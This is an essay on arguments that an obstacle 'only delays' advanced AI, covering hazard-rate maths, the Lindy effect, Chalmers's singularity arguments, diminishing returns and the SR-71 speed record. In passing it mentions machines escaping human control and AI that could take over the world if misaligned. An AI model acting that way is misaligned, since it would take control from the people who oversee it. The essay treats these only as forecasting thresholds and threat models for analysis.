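# Arguments that an obstacle only delays AI, and when they are valid

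## What does it mean to say that an obstacle only delays AI?

People make an only-delays argument when they accept that an obstacle to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is real but conclude that everyone can set it aside because it only postpones the outcome. The obstacle may be technical, such as a missing idea or a shortage of data, or deliberate, such as a law or an agreement among companies to slow down. People on every side of the debate about AI use the argument. It is sometimes sound, depending mostly on how long the delay lasts and what anyone could do with the time, but the usual short version leaves out both.

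A clear example is *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, which Scott Alexander published on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in May 2026. It responds to a common reason for not worrying about AI. Today's leading systems are large language models (LLMs), trained on very large amounts of text. Some sceptics hold that LLMs can never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. They think AGI would require a new paradigm, a different basic way of building AI, and conclude that it is too far off to worry about.

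Alexander accepts, for argument's sake, that LLMs cannot become AGI, but disputes that AGI must therefore be far off. He thinks that depends on how much of a new paradigm AGI needs, because the existing paradigms nest inside each other. Neural networks, loosely modelled on the brain, date from the 1950s. Modern deep learning, which stacks such networks in many layers, dates from about 2010, and the transformer, the design behind LLMs, dates from 2017. Two well-known sceptics, Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, think the field went wrong at that last stage. LeCun allows that the first AGI may still use deep learning, and Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. The missing piece may therefore be about as big an advance as the transformer or deep learning, and Alexander estimates a one-in-four chance that somebody finds a piece of that size within three to five years.

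### The argument, line by line

With nothing left implicit, the general form is this:

1. An obstacle stands between present AI and some outcome.
2. Sooner or later the obstacle will fall, or someone will find a way round it.
3. The outcome will then follow.
4. So the outcome will come, though later than it otherwise would.
5. A later arrival calls for the same decisions today as an earlier one.
6. So people deciding what to do today can ignore the obstacle.

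Lines 1 to 4 are the prediction step, a forecast about technology and the people who build it. Lines 5 and 6 are the practical step, a claim about what time is worth. Evidence for the forecast doesn't support the claim about time, but in conversation the word "only" often leads listeners who accept the forecast to accept the claim as well.

Alexander's version is stronger than the bare form. He supports line 3 by arguing that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went on scaling up, and that the big laboratories now have the computing power to try a new idea at full size. He also weakens line 5, claiming only that the likely delay is short enough for AGI to remain a concern for the late 2020s or early 2030s, not that a delay of any length would leave everything as it was. His conclusion therefore depends on an estimate of the delay. If the wait turned out to be sixty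 years, his forecast that a new paradigm will come could still be right, but the sceptics' lack of urgency would look much more reasonable.

The prediction step is much older than LLMs. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge declared that a technological "singularity", a transformation of human life by superhuman machines, was inevitable. He thought nobody could yet predict the route to it, and that the route was "not important", according to Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025). The paper contrasts his certainty with the more modest view of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who said in 2009 that the outcome depended on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. Bostrom thought both conditions were likely but neither was guaranteed. An only-delays argument can use this more modest view, but whoever makes the argument should then say how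 probable the outcome is.

### How one step can fail without the other

Someone who thinks a mere delay would change nothing may still doubt that a pause in AI development would only be a delay. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (forum writer wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, that investors are easily frightened, and that a pause would therefore probably cause an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and research. If that is right, line 2 is very doubtful, whether or not line 5 is true.

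In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) argues that AI development is unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She counts this in favour of stopping, since a stop that will end does less harm than one that might not. Opponents of a stop often start from nearly the same forecast and conclude that stopping is pointless. Their disagreement with her must therefore be about what the forecast implies for whether to stop.

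That step can also change from true to false while the forecast stays the same. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks a pause made little sense when campaigners called for one in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time, because the models were too weak to show the dangerous behaviour that researchers needed to study. By September 2026 he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided that developers spent it on safety research, which includes testing AI systems and aligning them (making them pursue the goals their developers intend). One can doubt his judgement about 2023, but a pause in either year would have been temporary, and on his account only the later one would have been worth much.

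Line 5 is most plausible if building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because a delay would then change the date of the roll but not the odds. Even then, the extra years would be worth something to people. Amodei (2026) rejects this picture in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He thinks the odds depend on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, and if he is right, time to make better choices has value. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that safety progress takes time. He expects AI systems to take over much of the research, but says it will still matter how much time they have. Both men work at Anthropic, though Carlsmith writes only for himself.

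### The same argument in other disputes

Opponents of a proposed slowdown say other companies or countries will build the same systems a little later, so holding back changes only when they are built.

A second dispute concerns American limits on the export of AI chips to China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that critics of the limits, among them Jensen Huang, who led the chip company Nvidia until November 2026, say that tightening them would only speed China towards making its own chips. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models could lag by up to nine months.

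Some people are reassured by the belief that making a dangerous pathogen takes hands-on laboratory skill, which no chatbot can supply. Others respond that better coaching and laboratory robots will eventually supply that skill.

The argument that an obstacle only delays AI is used here against campaigners for a slowdown, defenders of a trade policy and people who doubt a danger, and few readers will sympathise with all three groups. A reader who finds the argument strong against the campaigners but weak against the doubters, or the reverse, should be able to identify which of the six lines is true in one dispute and false in the other.

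### The opposite error

Some sceptics make the opposite mistake and conclude that because AGI is not coming soon, it is not worth preparing for. According to an overview of AGI scepticism on the forum LessWrong, for example, the philosopher Daniel Dennett considered AGI risk an "imprudent pastime" that draws attention away from more immediate threats, and Alfred Nordmann, also a philosopher, held that ethical concern is too scarce a resource to spend on unlikely futures. But people can doubt the danger and still support work on it. The same overview describes a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence whose members were sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of machines escaping human control on a large scale, but still thought more research worthwhile on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems.

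Dennett and Nordmann are right that attention is limited, but whether preparation can wait depends on how long it takes and how far off AI is. Forecasts of the wait have shortened a great deal. Helen Toner reports in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025) that industry leaders and traditional sceptics alike now expect human-level AI in three to twenty years. Before ChatGPT, people with "long timelines" saw no evidence that very advanced AI would arrive within about thirty years, and thought society should attend to bias, surveillance and poor labour conditions instead. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls that a perfectly sensible position for its time. Those who wanted to start at once replied that the preparations could take years or decades, since they included safety research, international agreement on which systems are too dangerous to build, and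 better security at AI companies. If preparation takes fifteen years, there is room to put it off when AI is forty years away, but very little when AI is twenty years away.

People who make either error ignore how long the delay would last. Those who say "only a delay" treat any finite wait as no wait, while those who say "not soon, so why bother" treat a long wait as endless. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the example of writing a book to show how the length of the wait affects a plan. A book takes about five years to have any real effect on the world. Ord gives a one-in-five chance that AI will transform the world before then, so a new book on the subject keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. A project that needed thirty years would lose far more. The length of the wait can even turn a good policy into a bad one. Ord warns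 that if transformative AI comes only in 2035, export limits may well have backfired by giving China thirteen years to get good at making chips.

People who agree that time matters can disagree about how much of it they need. Amodei hopes an extra year or two would help a great deal. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows. By his estimates, an extra year would help but not nearly enough, so neither "only a delay" nor "problem solved" describes it accurately.

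Anyone who says that an obstacle delays AI should also specify which threshold of AI progress they mean, because a missing idea could delay one for decades and another hardly at all. Experts use "AGI" in such different ways that Toner prefers "human-level AI", which is at least obviously vague. Ord keeps the term and compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can't say exactly when they entered the cloud, but the idea of being inside it still helped them plan the climb. He bases his own forecasts on a threshold defined by consequences, roughly AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

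### Hazard rates

Statisticians use a hazard rate to describe how long something is likely to last. It is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose that an obstacle has a hazard rate of 5 percent a year of being overcome. Out of a hundred such obstacles, five are overcome in the first year and 5 percent of the remaining 95 in the second, which leaves about 90. After ten years, about 60 remain. A single such obstacle therefore has about a 60 percent chance of outlasting the decade, even though it is certain to be overcome eventually.

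The general formula needs one more quantity, the cumulative hazard H(t), which is the hazard rate added up from the start to time t. The chance S(t) that the obstacle still stands at time t is

S(t) = exp(−H(t)).

The reason is that in each short stretch of time the chance of survival shrinks by a fraction equal to the hazard rate times the length of the stretch, and repeated shrinking by a fraction gives an exponential. For the example, H is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, and exp(−0.5) is 0.61. (Multiplying 0.95 by itself ten times gives 0.60; the formula lets the hazard act continuously and not once a year.)

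| Constant hazard per year | Wait with an even chance of being over | Chance of still standing after 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 90% | 74% |
| 5% | 14 years | 61% | 22% |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 14% | 0.2% |

"It will fall eventually" is true in every row, but someone deciding whether to begin a ten-year research programme that has to finish before the obstacle falls would start without much worry in the top row and look for something quicker in the bottom one. Ord's one-in-five chance within five years corresponds to a constant hazard of about 4.5 percent a year, close to the middle row. These figures cover only the wait for the obstacle to fall. Any time between its fall and the outcome (the gap in line 3) is additional.

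In practice, the hazard can change over time. It rises with more researchers and money, and drops if funding collapses. Beliefs can affect it too. Fisher and Severini warn that companies and states convinced that AGI is inevitable will race to build it first, and so help to make it inevitable. The formula still works when the hazard changes, because H is the total hazard accumulated so far. "Eventually" then means that H grows without limit, so S approaches zero. If the hazard shrinks fast enough, H levels off instead, and there is some chance that the obstacle is never overcome.

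## How can a temporary obstacle be told from a permanent one?

Nobody can observe a cumulative hazard directly, so people who call an obstacle to AI temporary need other grounds for the claim. The philosopher David Chalmers tries to supply them in *The Singularity* (2010). His main subject is superintelligence, meaning AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, but he first gives two arguments for expecting human-level AI, one from the brain and one from evolution. Both conclude that it will come "before long", meaning within centuries, unless there is a defeater. A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a ban or lack of interest.

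### The brain and evolution as evidence

The argument from brain emulation has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

It follows that there will be AI before long unless something prevents it. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce its behavior.

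Chalmers considers the brain a machine because every organ of the body appears to be a system of parts that obey natural laws. He expects that people will be able to emulate it because a simulation can follow physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and because biologists keep getting better at understanding and simulating living things. His last premise, that emulating the brain would produce AI, is close to a definition, since he measures intelligence by behaviour.

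Critics have attacked each premise. John Searle and Ned Block argued that an emulated brain might have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside because a machine that merely behaved like a superintelligence would change the world just as much. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computational machine could match human thought. Chalmers answers that AI need not be computational in their sense, and that if the brain relies on unusual quantum processes, as Penrose thinks, engineers could build a machine that relies on them too. Alexander argues similarly when he concedes the point about LLMs but points to other kinds of machine. A more damaging objection is that the brain is driven partly by something non-physical that nobody could copy. Chalmers sees little evidence for this, though he doesn't regard the matter as settled.

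The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, so people can too, before long. Engineers should need far less time than evolution did because they have foresight, which evolution lacked.

Chalmers later lost some confidence in this second argument. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his response to 26 commentaries on his paper, he gave it a secondary role behind emulation. One worry was that intelligence might depend on a history too complex to repeat. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised another, that intelligence may evolve on very few planets, through extraordinary luck. Any beings who ask how easily intelligence evolves must come from a planet where it did, so its evolution on Earth is weak evidence that it evolves easily. The separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses is better evidence, because humans could have existed to ask the question even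 if octopuses had never become intelligent.

The emulation argument matters even if nobody builds AI that way. As Chalmers points out, people could copy a brain by brute force without much theory of how intelligence works. If so, the lack of such a theory can't block AI permanently, because at least one route doesn't need it.

The two arguments support the claim that human-level AI is possible and that people will be able to build it, but not that anyone will. Chalmers gets from "can" to "will" by defining a capacity as something people will exercise if they are sufficiently motivated and circumstances are reasonably favourable. He counts anything that might go wrong with motives or circumstances as a defeater, and his conclusion holds only if there are no defeaters.

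Chalmers counts something as a defeater only if it keeps people from using a capacity they already have. If anything that prevented AI counted, his conclusion would be empty, since any prediction comes true unless something prevents it. With the restriction, his conclusion would be false if people never acquired the capacity. But it isn't a forecast until someone adds the probability of a defeater, and an argument that an obstacle only delays AI needs a forecast.

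The arguments don't supply a useful date either. In 2010 Chalmers gave human-level AI a somewhat better than even chance of arriving before 2100 and said he would be surprised if it came within three decades. He based this on the history of the field, where the hard part had been finding the right algorithms. The forecasts Toner describes are now far shorter. For brain emulation, Chalmers later suggested that simulating individual brain cells and their connections well might take until about 2100, with another century for whatever else matters in the brain's structure and a third for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". Someone who accepts all of this can conclude only that the obstacles will probably be overcome within three hundred years, which is little help in deciding what to do this decade.

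### Chalmers's three kinds of obstacle

Chalmers also asks what could prevent an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one until one is superintelligent. He sorts the possibilities into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles.

Structural obstacles concern how far intelligence can go and how hard it is to increase. Humans might already be close to the highest level possible, though Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the ceiling. Higher levels might also exist but be too hard for designers as clever as humans to reach. Chalmers calls this a failure of takeoff, and doubts it partly because of his arguments about the brain and evolution. The structural obstacle he takes most seriously is diminishing returns, where a 10 percent improvement in one generation of machines leads to 5 percent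 in the next, then 2.5 percent.

A correlation obstacle would arise if machines kept getting better at, say, programming without getting better at anything else people care about, such as science or war. Chalmers replies that the programming machines would not need those other abilities if they could design machines that had them. He still regards how strongly the abilities are linked as an open question.

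Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, which Chalmers divides into situational and motivational ones. Situational defeaters include disasters and shortages. Chalmers says he can't rule out a global war that stops technological progress. He notes that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource, but expects foreseeable energy supplies to last through many generations of improving machines. Motivational defeaters involve choices. People might stop wanting to build human-level AI as it came closer, or governments might prevent it by legal, financial or military means. Machines smarter than humans might also decline to build successors, either because their designers made them reluctant or because they saw that successors would be against their interests.

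Chalmers thinks that the most likely defeaters are motivational. He doesn't argue for this separately, but it fits his other judgements. He finds the structural and correlation obstacles answerable, at least at first sight, and he expects resources to hold out, which leaves disasters and decisions. But he is not confident that anyone will decide to stop or that a ban could hold indefinitely. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent advanced AI, because prevention would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first. That is an only-delays argument, and officials who believe it have less reason to attempt a ban, which makes this defeater less likely.

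### Do diminishing returns set a ceiling?

Chalmers's argument in *The Singularity* requires that the returns to intelligence not diminish over many generations of machines. He assumes that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that Alan Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important.

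The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds this evidence far too thin. Turing worked at the start of computing, when the easy discoveries remained to be made, so his success is poor evidence about the hundredth round of improvement. Many of his contemporaries may also have been more intelligent but much worse at designing computers, which would mean that intelligence and design ability are different things. Both criticisms seem right. Chalmers had already conceded in his reply that he had no knockdown argument, and that his case might depend largely on this assumption.

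Thorstad also gives evidence that returns to research diminish. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish that are easy to catch go first. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty drugs approved by the American regulator in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers doubled the capacity of their hardware about every two years, but the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad sees no reason why machines would escape the problem, because it comes from the supply of discoveries and not from the researchers.

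Bottlenecks make it harder to tell a temporary obstacle from a permanent one. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process runs at most ten times faster. Self-improving AI would still have to wait for mines, factories and power stations, and a single slow component could hold up the rest.

Thorstad's evidence from performance is weaker. He reports that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in measures such as chess ratings. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is exponential growth in those odds. Chalmers had warned that almost any argument for explosive growth that works on one scale of intelligence will fail on another.

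Whether diminishing returns stop progress or only delay it depends on how fast they diminish. If successive generations of machines bring gains of 10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on, halving each time, the machines never get more than about 21 percent above where they started. If the gains are instead 10 percent, 5 percent, 3.3 percent, 2.5 percent and so on, with each equal to 10 percent divided by the generation's number, they add up without limit. But doubling the starting level takes more than 600 generations, and doubling it again takes about a thousand times as many. If a generation lasted one hour, the first doubling would take less than a month and the second about seventy years. Gains that halve each time would rule out superintelligence by this route, while the slower decline would only postpone it, though perhaps for so long that few people would care about the difference.

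Nobody knows which pattern AI would follow. Research on drugs and chips got harder but continued, and the chip industry made up for lower productivity by spending much more. It is much easier to show that a limit exists than to say how high it is. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, another post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander accepts that every exponential trend eventually flattens, but he collects examples of forecasters who expected it too soon. In early 2026, for instance, a team at the Wharton business school fitted a flattening curve to a graph of AI capabilities, and the next model exceeded it. Thorstad gives an example of the opposite mistake, a 1960 model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

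Thorstad's objection also leaves much of the only-delays argument intact. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, and disputes only the explosive growth that Chalmers expects afterwards, so someone can accept everything he says about diminishing returns and still worry about AGI.

### When an obstacle is certain to fall

An obstacle is sure to fall eventually if its cumulative hazard H grows without limit. If H levels off at some value L, the obstacle has a chance of exp(−L) of lasting forever. Ord (2023) mentions this case in a note in *The Lindy Effect*. The standard definition of a hazard rate excludes it because standard lifetimes always end, but the mathematics extends to cover it.

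With a constant hazard of 2 percent a year, the cumulative hazard H reaches 1 after 50 years, which leaves a 37 percent chance that the obstacle still stands. After that, the chance keeps falling towards zero.

Now take an obstacle whose hazard is 0.1 × exp(−0.1t), where t is the time in years. The hazard starts at 10 percent a year, five times as high as in the constant case, but it drops to 3.7 percent after ten years and to less than 0.1 percent after fifty. This might happen if researchers tried all the promising ideas early, failed, and moved to other fields. Adding up the hazard from the start gives

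H(t) = 1 − exp(−0.1t),

which gets ever closer to 1 and never passes it. The chance that the obstacle still stands therefore never falls below exp(−1), or 37 percent.

| Time | Still standing, constant hazard of 2% | Still standing, fading hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 82% | 53% |
| 50 years | 37% | 37% |
| 100 years | 14% | 37% |
| 200 years | 2% | 37% |
| In the end | 0% | 37% |

For the first few decades, the obstacle with the fading hazard looks easier to overcome. At 50 years, the two obstacles have the same chance of having survived, to the nearest percent, but their prospects differ sharply from then on. The one with the fading hazard starts with a 37 percent chance of being permanent, which rises to 69 percent if it is still there after ten years and 99 percent if it is still there after fifty. Ord notes that in such cases the chance of lasting forever rises with age. He treats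 this as a generalisation of the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have lasted long to last longer.

An obstacle can be certain to fall eventually even if its hazard keeps declining. With a hazard of 1/(10 + t), which also starts at 10 percent a year, half of obstacles are still standing after 10 years and a tenth after 90, but all of them fall eventually because H grows without limit, though very slowly. Showing that progress has slowed is therefore not enough to argue that an obstacle might be permanent. One also has to explain why people would stop trying, or why their attempts would become hopeless so quickly that even an endless series of them might fail.

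A ban's supporters have to win every year to keep it in place, so it lasts forever only if the yearly chance of repeal falls fast enough. That is a demanding condition, but a ban can matter without lasting forever, and some have lasted a long time.

### When something else happens first

Even if an obstacle is certain to fall as long as people keep working on it, the outcome it blocks may never come, because something else may end the work first. If the obstacle falls at a hazard of 5 percent a year, and a war or a permanent ban ends the project for good at a hazard of 1 percent a year, the probability that the obstacle falls first is 5/(5 + 1), or about 83 percent.

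The longer derivation gives the same answer. The chance that neither event has happened by time t is exp(−0.06t). Multiplying this by 0.05 gives the rate at which the obstacle is overcome at time t with the project still running, and integrating this rate over all future time gives 0.05/0.06.

In the remaining sixth of cases the outcome never comes. That share grows if the obstacle is harder. If the obstacle has a 0.5 percent chance of being overcome each year, against the same 1 percent chance that something ends the work, it is overcome first in only a third of cases. A long delay can therefore change whether something happens as well as when, because it leaves more time for other events to prevent it. People who say that an obstacle "only" delays AI are assuming that nothing is likely to end the work in the meantime.

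That assumption may be nearly right for AI, because few competing events would permanently prevent the outcome. A funding slump like the one wolajacy fears would add years to the wait, but it would prevent the outcome only if investors never came back, which is unlikely if Grace is right. The 1 percent in the example is only an illustration.

### A speed record that nobody paid to break

One obstacle in aviation has lasted for half a century, although nature does not require it. On 28 July 1976, Eldon Joersz flew an SR-71 Blackbird, a US Air Force spy plane, at 3,529.56 kilometres an hour, about 3.3 times the speed of sound, according to *40 Years Ago Today* (2016) by FAI, the body that certifies aviation records. *SR-71 successor?* (New Atlas, 2026) reports that the SR-71 still holds the official speed record for a crewed, air-breathing jet.

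Faster flight was clearly possible. The rocket-powered X-15 had already reached Mach 6.7 in 1967, according to the Air Force Flight Test Center's *October 3, 1967*. Even the SR-71 may not have reached its limit. Altman, Newdick and Rogoway (2026) write in *Could NASA's SR-71 Blackbird Be Modified To Reach Mach 4?* that the airframe could go beyond its known top speed.

Alexander uses the airspeed record as an example of progress that levelled off. Each technology improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. Propellers gave way to jets, and jets to ramjets, which reached their limits at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. There was not enough economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. He thinks a smart engineer could have worked out the technical limit, and a smart economist could have predicted that no country would pay to go beyond it.

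The later history of the SR-71 supports the economist, because an Air Force that would not pay to fly its fastest jet was unlikely to pay for a faster one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Going Nowhere Fast* (2011) describes how Air Force leaders and congressional staff came to favour retiring the plane in the late 1980s. It was expensive to run, and satellites and other aircraft could do most of its work. The Pentagon also reported that a successor was under development. The SR-71 made what was meant to be its last flight in 1990. During the Gulf crisis that followed, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, twice asked for it back without success. By 1994 there was still no replacement, and Congress provided $100 million to revive the SR-71. The Air Force didn't want it, halted operations in 1996 and began retiring the aircraft permanently in 1998.

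Some money has since returned. *High-Speed Aircraft Startup Hermeus Joins Forces With Northrop Grumman* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that Hermeus flew an uncrewed jet faster than sound in May 2026 and hopes to take the next version past Mach 2. The company eventually aims for hypersonic flight, above Mach 5. But an Air Force project for a reusable hypersonic aircraft, which awarded its main contract in 2022, ran into budget trouble and other difficulties. Designers have also long wanted a practical engine that works from take-off to hypersonic speeds. Lack of will was probably only part of the obstacle, although more money would have given engineers a chance to solve the rest.

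Someone who said in 1976 that the lack of a buyer only delayed faster jets may still turn out to be right, but anyone who planned on having such a jet soon would still be waiting fifty years later.

### Signs that an obstacle will last

Chalmers sorts obstacles by the step they would block, but the reason an obstacle persists is a better guide to how long it will last. It may persist because of a limit of nature, a missing idea, a scarce resource or a lack of will.

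A limit of nature applies to every method, including those nobody has invented yet. Anyone who claims to have found one should be able to derive it from a physical law or a mathematical proof, and a single working example can refute the claim. The X-15 is such an example for aircraft speed, and the human brain is one for human-level intelligence. No working example of superintelligence exists, so a natural limit could still prevent it, though Chalmers gives good reasons to doubt that humans are near that limit.

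People often mistake a limit on one method for a limit on what can be achieved. Thorstad points out that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, which makes it very hard to keep shrinking them. He accepts that engineers may find other methods, but expects progress to slow while they look.

When the obstacle is a missing idea, nobody can write down a plan for overcoming it, even if a working example exists. Experts disagree about what to try next, and a bigger budget pays for more attempts without making it clearer when one will succeed. Chalmers describes most of the history of AI this way, as a series of methods whose pioneers made optimistic predictions that ended in disappointment. There is usually little reason to think such an obstacle is permanent as long as capable people keep looking for the idea. It is much harder to say how long the obstacle will last,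 and past failures are sometimes the only evidence.

A scarce resource is easier to forecast because engineers know what they need and can estimate its cost. They can say how many chips or how much electricity is required, and extra spending brings visible progress. The main risk is that the cost grows faster than the money available, in which case the obstacle may last even though everyone knows how to remove it. Chalmers remarks that the line is blurry here, since one could describe people who lack the necessary resources either as unable to do something or as able to do it but in unfavourable circumstances.

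Lack of will is the most likely explanation when somebody could pay the price and doesn't. Sometimes the ability existed earlier and lapsed. Lockheed, which built the SR-71, offered to return three of the planes to service for a year for $79.4 million, so they weren't grounded for lack of knowledge or money. Technical forecasts help little in such a case. It is more useful to ask who would benefit and whether they have a good enough substitute, as the Air Force had in its satellites. The answers can change within a single budget, so an obstacle of this kind may disappear almost overnight or last for generations. Investors are now eager to pay for AI, so for now a lack of will would probably have to come from a law or an agreement to hold back, and it would last only as long as supporters could keep that law or agreement in force.

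## How long will an obstacle last if nobody knows how to remove it?

When removing an obstacle takes an idea that nobody has had yet, the best clue to how much longer the obstacle will last may be how long it has already lasted. Forecasters use the Lindy effect to turn that age into a prediction. In its usual form, the rule gives anything that has lasted a certain time an even chance of lasting at least that long again. *Lindy's Law and the Longevity of Scientific Theories* (2025) traces the name to Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where people in show business discussed which comedy shows had succeeded or failed.

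### Where the rule comes from

Ord shows that the Lindy effect appears even when the hazard rate is constant, if the forecaster doesn't know what the rate is. If the forecaster knows that researchers have a 5 percent chance of overcoming an obstacle each year, the chance for next year is 5 percent whether the obstacle has stood for two years or fifty.

Suppose an obstacle's yearly rate of removal is equally likely to be 1, 5 or 20 percent, which makes the average 8.7 percent. The obstacle has a 90 percent chance of lasting ten years at the 1 percent rate, but only a 14 percent chance at the 20 percent rate. If it does last ten years, weighting each rate by the chance of that happening reduces the probability of the 20 percent rate to 8 percent and the average rate to 4 percent. If it lasts thirty years, the average falls to 2 percent. The average falls because the forecaster has learned that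 the obstacle was probably hard to remove from the start, not because it has become harder.

Ord does the same with every rate k from zero up to some maximum K, treating them all as equally likely. An obstacle with hazard rate k lasts at least t years with probability exp(−kt). Averaging over all the rates gives

S(t) = (1 − exp(−Kt)) / (Kt).

Once Kt is large, the exponential term is negligible and S(t) is close to 1/(Kt). For an obstacle that has already lasted t years, the chance of lasting x more is S(t + x)/S(t). K cancels, which leaves t/(t + x). The chance that it ends within x more years is therefore

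x/(t + x).

The probability is one half when x equals t, so the median remaining wait equals the wait so far. The average remaining wait is infinite because a small chance of extremely long waits dominates it.

Pierre-Simon Laplace found a similar formula in 1814. He imagined drawing balls from an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportion, putting each back before drawing the next. Someone who first considers every proportion equally likely and then draws n white balls in a row should give the next ball a 1/(n + 2) chance of being black, and the run of white balls about an even chance of lasting another n draws.

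The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived the same formula in a different way, as Caves recounts in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000). Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He reasoned that the date of his visit was not special, so it had a 50 percent chance of falling in the middle half of the Wall's life. If it did, the Wall would last another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years after his visit.

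### Alexander's calculation and the part he leaves out

Alexander used this rule in his Astral Codex Ten post of May 2026 to estimate a one-in-four chance that somebody will find the missing piece within three to five years. The transformer was then nine years old and deep learning was sixteen, so the median wait was nine years for another advance as large as the transformer and sixteen years for one as large as deep learning. Solving x/(9 + x) = 1/4 gives three years for the smaller advance, and replacing 9 with 16 gives 5.3 years for the larger, which he rounds to five. He points out that people who expect LLMs to become AGI think it will take about three to five years too.

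The same formula gives an equal chance to some very long waits, which he doesn't mention.

| | Advance as large as the transformer | Advance as large as deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of coming within | 1 year | 1.8 years |
| 25% chance of coming within | 3 years | 5.3 years |
| Even chance of coming within | 9 years | 16 years |
| 25% chance of taking more than | 27 years | 48 years |
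| 10% chance of taking more than | 81 years | 144 years |

Anyone who accepts the first three rows has to accept the last two. "Soon" is a poor summary of them, since even the smaller advance is three times as likely to take more than three years as to take less. A sceptic who sees no need to prepare because the missing idea is at least thirty years away is relying on something that has a 23 percent chance of being true for the smaller advance and 35 percent for the larger. A ten-year research programme that had to finish before the idea arrived would have a 47 percent chance of finishing in time in the first case and 62 percent in the second. The obstacle should therefore count in a decision about whether to start the programme, though it doesn't guarantee enough time to finish.

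In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander applies the formula instead to how long AI will keep improving at its present pace. Most people date scaling up from 2019, so the trend was seven years old, and the chance that it would end within two more years was 2/(7 + 2), or 22 percent. He offers this as a default for people who distrust detailed models of AI progress, and admits he doesn't know what the statistical assumption behind it means for AI. He says the trend should last another seven years "on average", but this is correct only for the median. The distribution again has a long tail, with a 25 percent chance that the trend lasts more than 21 further years.

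The date given by a prediction of this kind moves later as time passes. If nobody has matched the transformer by 2033, the median remaining wait will have grown to sixteen years. Some commenters on Astral Codex Ten found this absurd, because a forecast that was right today would become wrong later. Another compared it to a video game in which defeated enemies sometimes drop a rare item. If a player doesn't know how rare the item is, the longer they have searched without finding it, the longer they should expect to keep searching. Waiting for a bus is different because the passenger knows roughly how often buses run. Nobody knows how often new paradigms arrive, so a long wait is no reason to think one is overdue.

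### How big is the missing piece?

The calculation needs a past advance about as large as the missing one, and which advance to choose depends on what today's systems lack. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, a 2022 reply to Alexander, Marcus gave a 90 percent chance that AI needed a new paradigm, compared with Alexander's 60 percent. Marcus also gave an 80 percent chance, compared with Alexander's 34 percent, that the answer would include symbol manipulation, in which a machine applies explicit rules to discrete symbols, as in algebra.

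Marcus argued that developers had given scaling a very thorough and expensive trial, and that the remaining failures were evidence for trying something else, though he didn't claim to have proved that scaling would fail. He cited a large study of language models, with 442 authors, which found that many abilities improved as models grew but some didn't, and concluded that those would need new approaches. He thought a general intelligence would have to build models of a changing world, reason about them, and keep them in a long-term memory that it could search reliably. He put the chance of reaching general intelligence by scaling existing designs alone at under 20 percent.

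Models have improved so much since 2022 that their failures then are weak evidence about today's models. But developers did more than make the old design bigger. Alexander's own list of landmarks dates the training of chatbots on human feedback to 2022 and chain of thought, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, to 2024. Marcus said he would count making the language model one component of a larger system, with a separate memory for storing and retrieving statements, as a paradigm shift. Many current systems come fairly close, since they keep notes in files and write and run ordinary programs. Marcus may have been right that something was missing, and if so, part of it arrived within four years.

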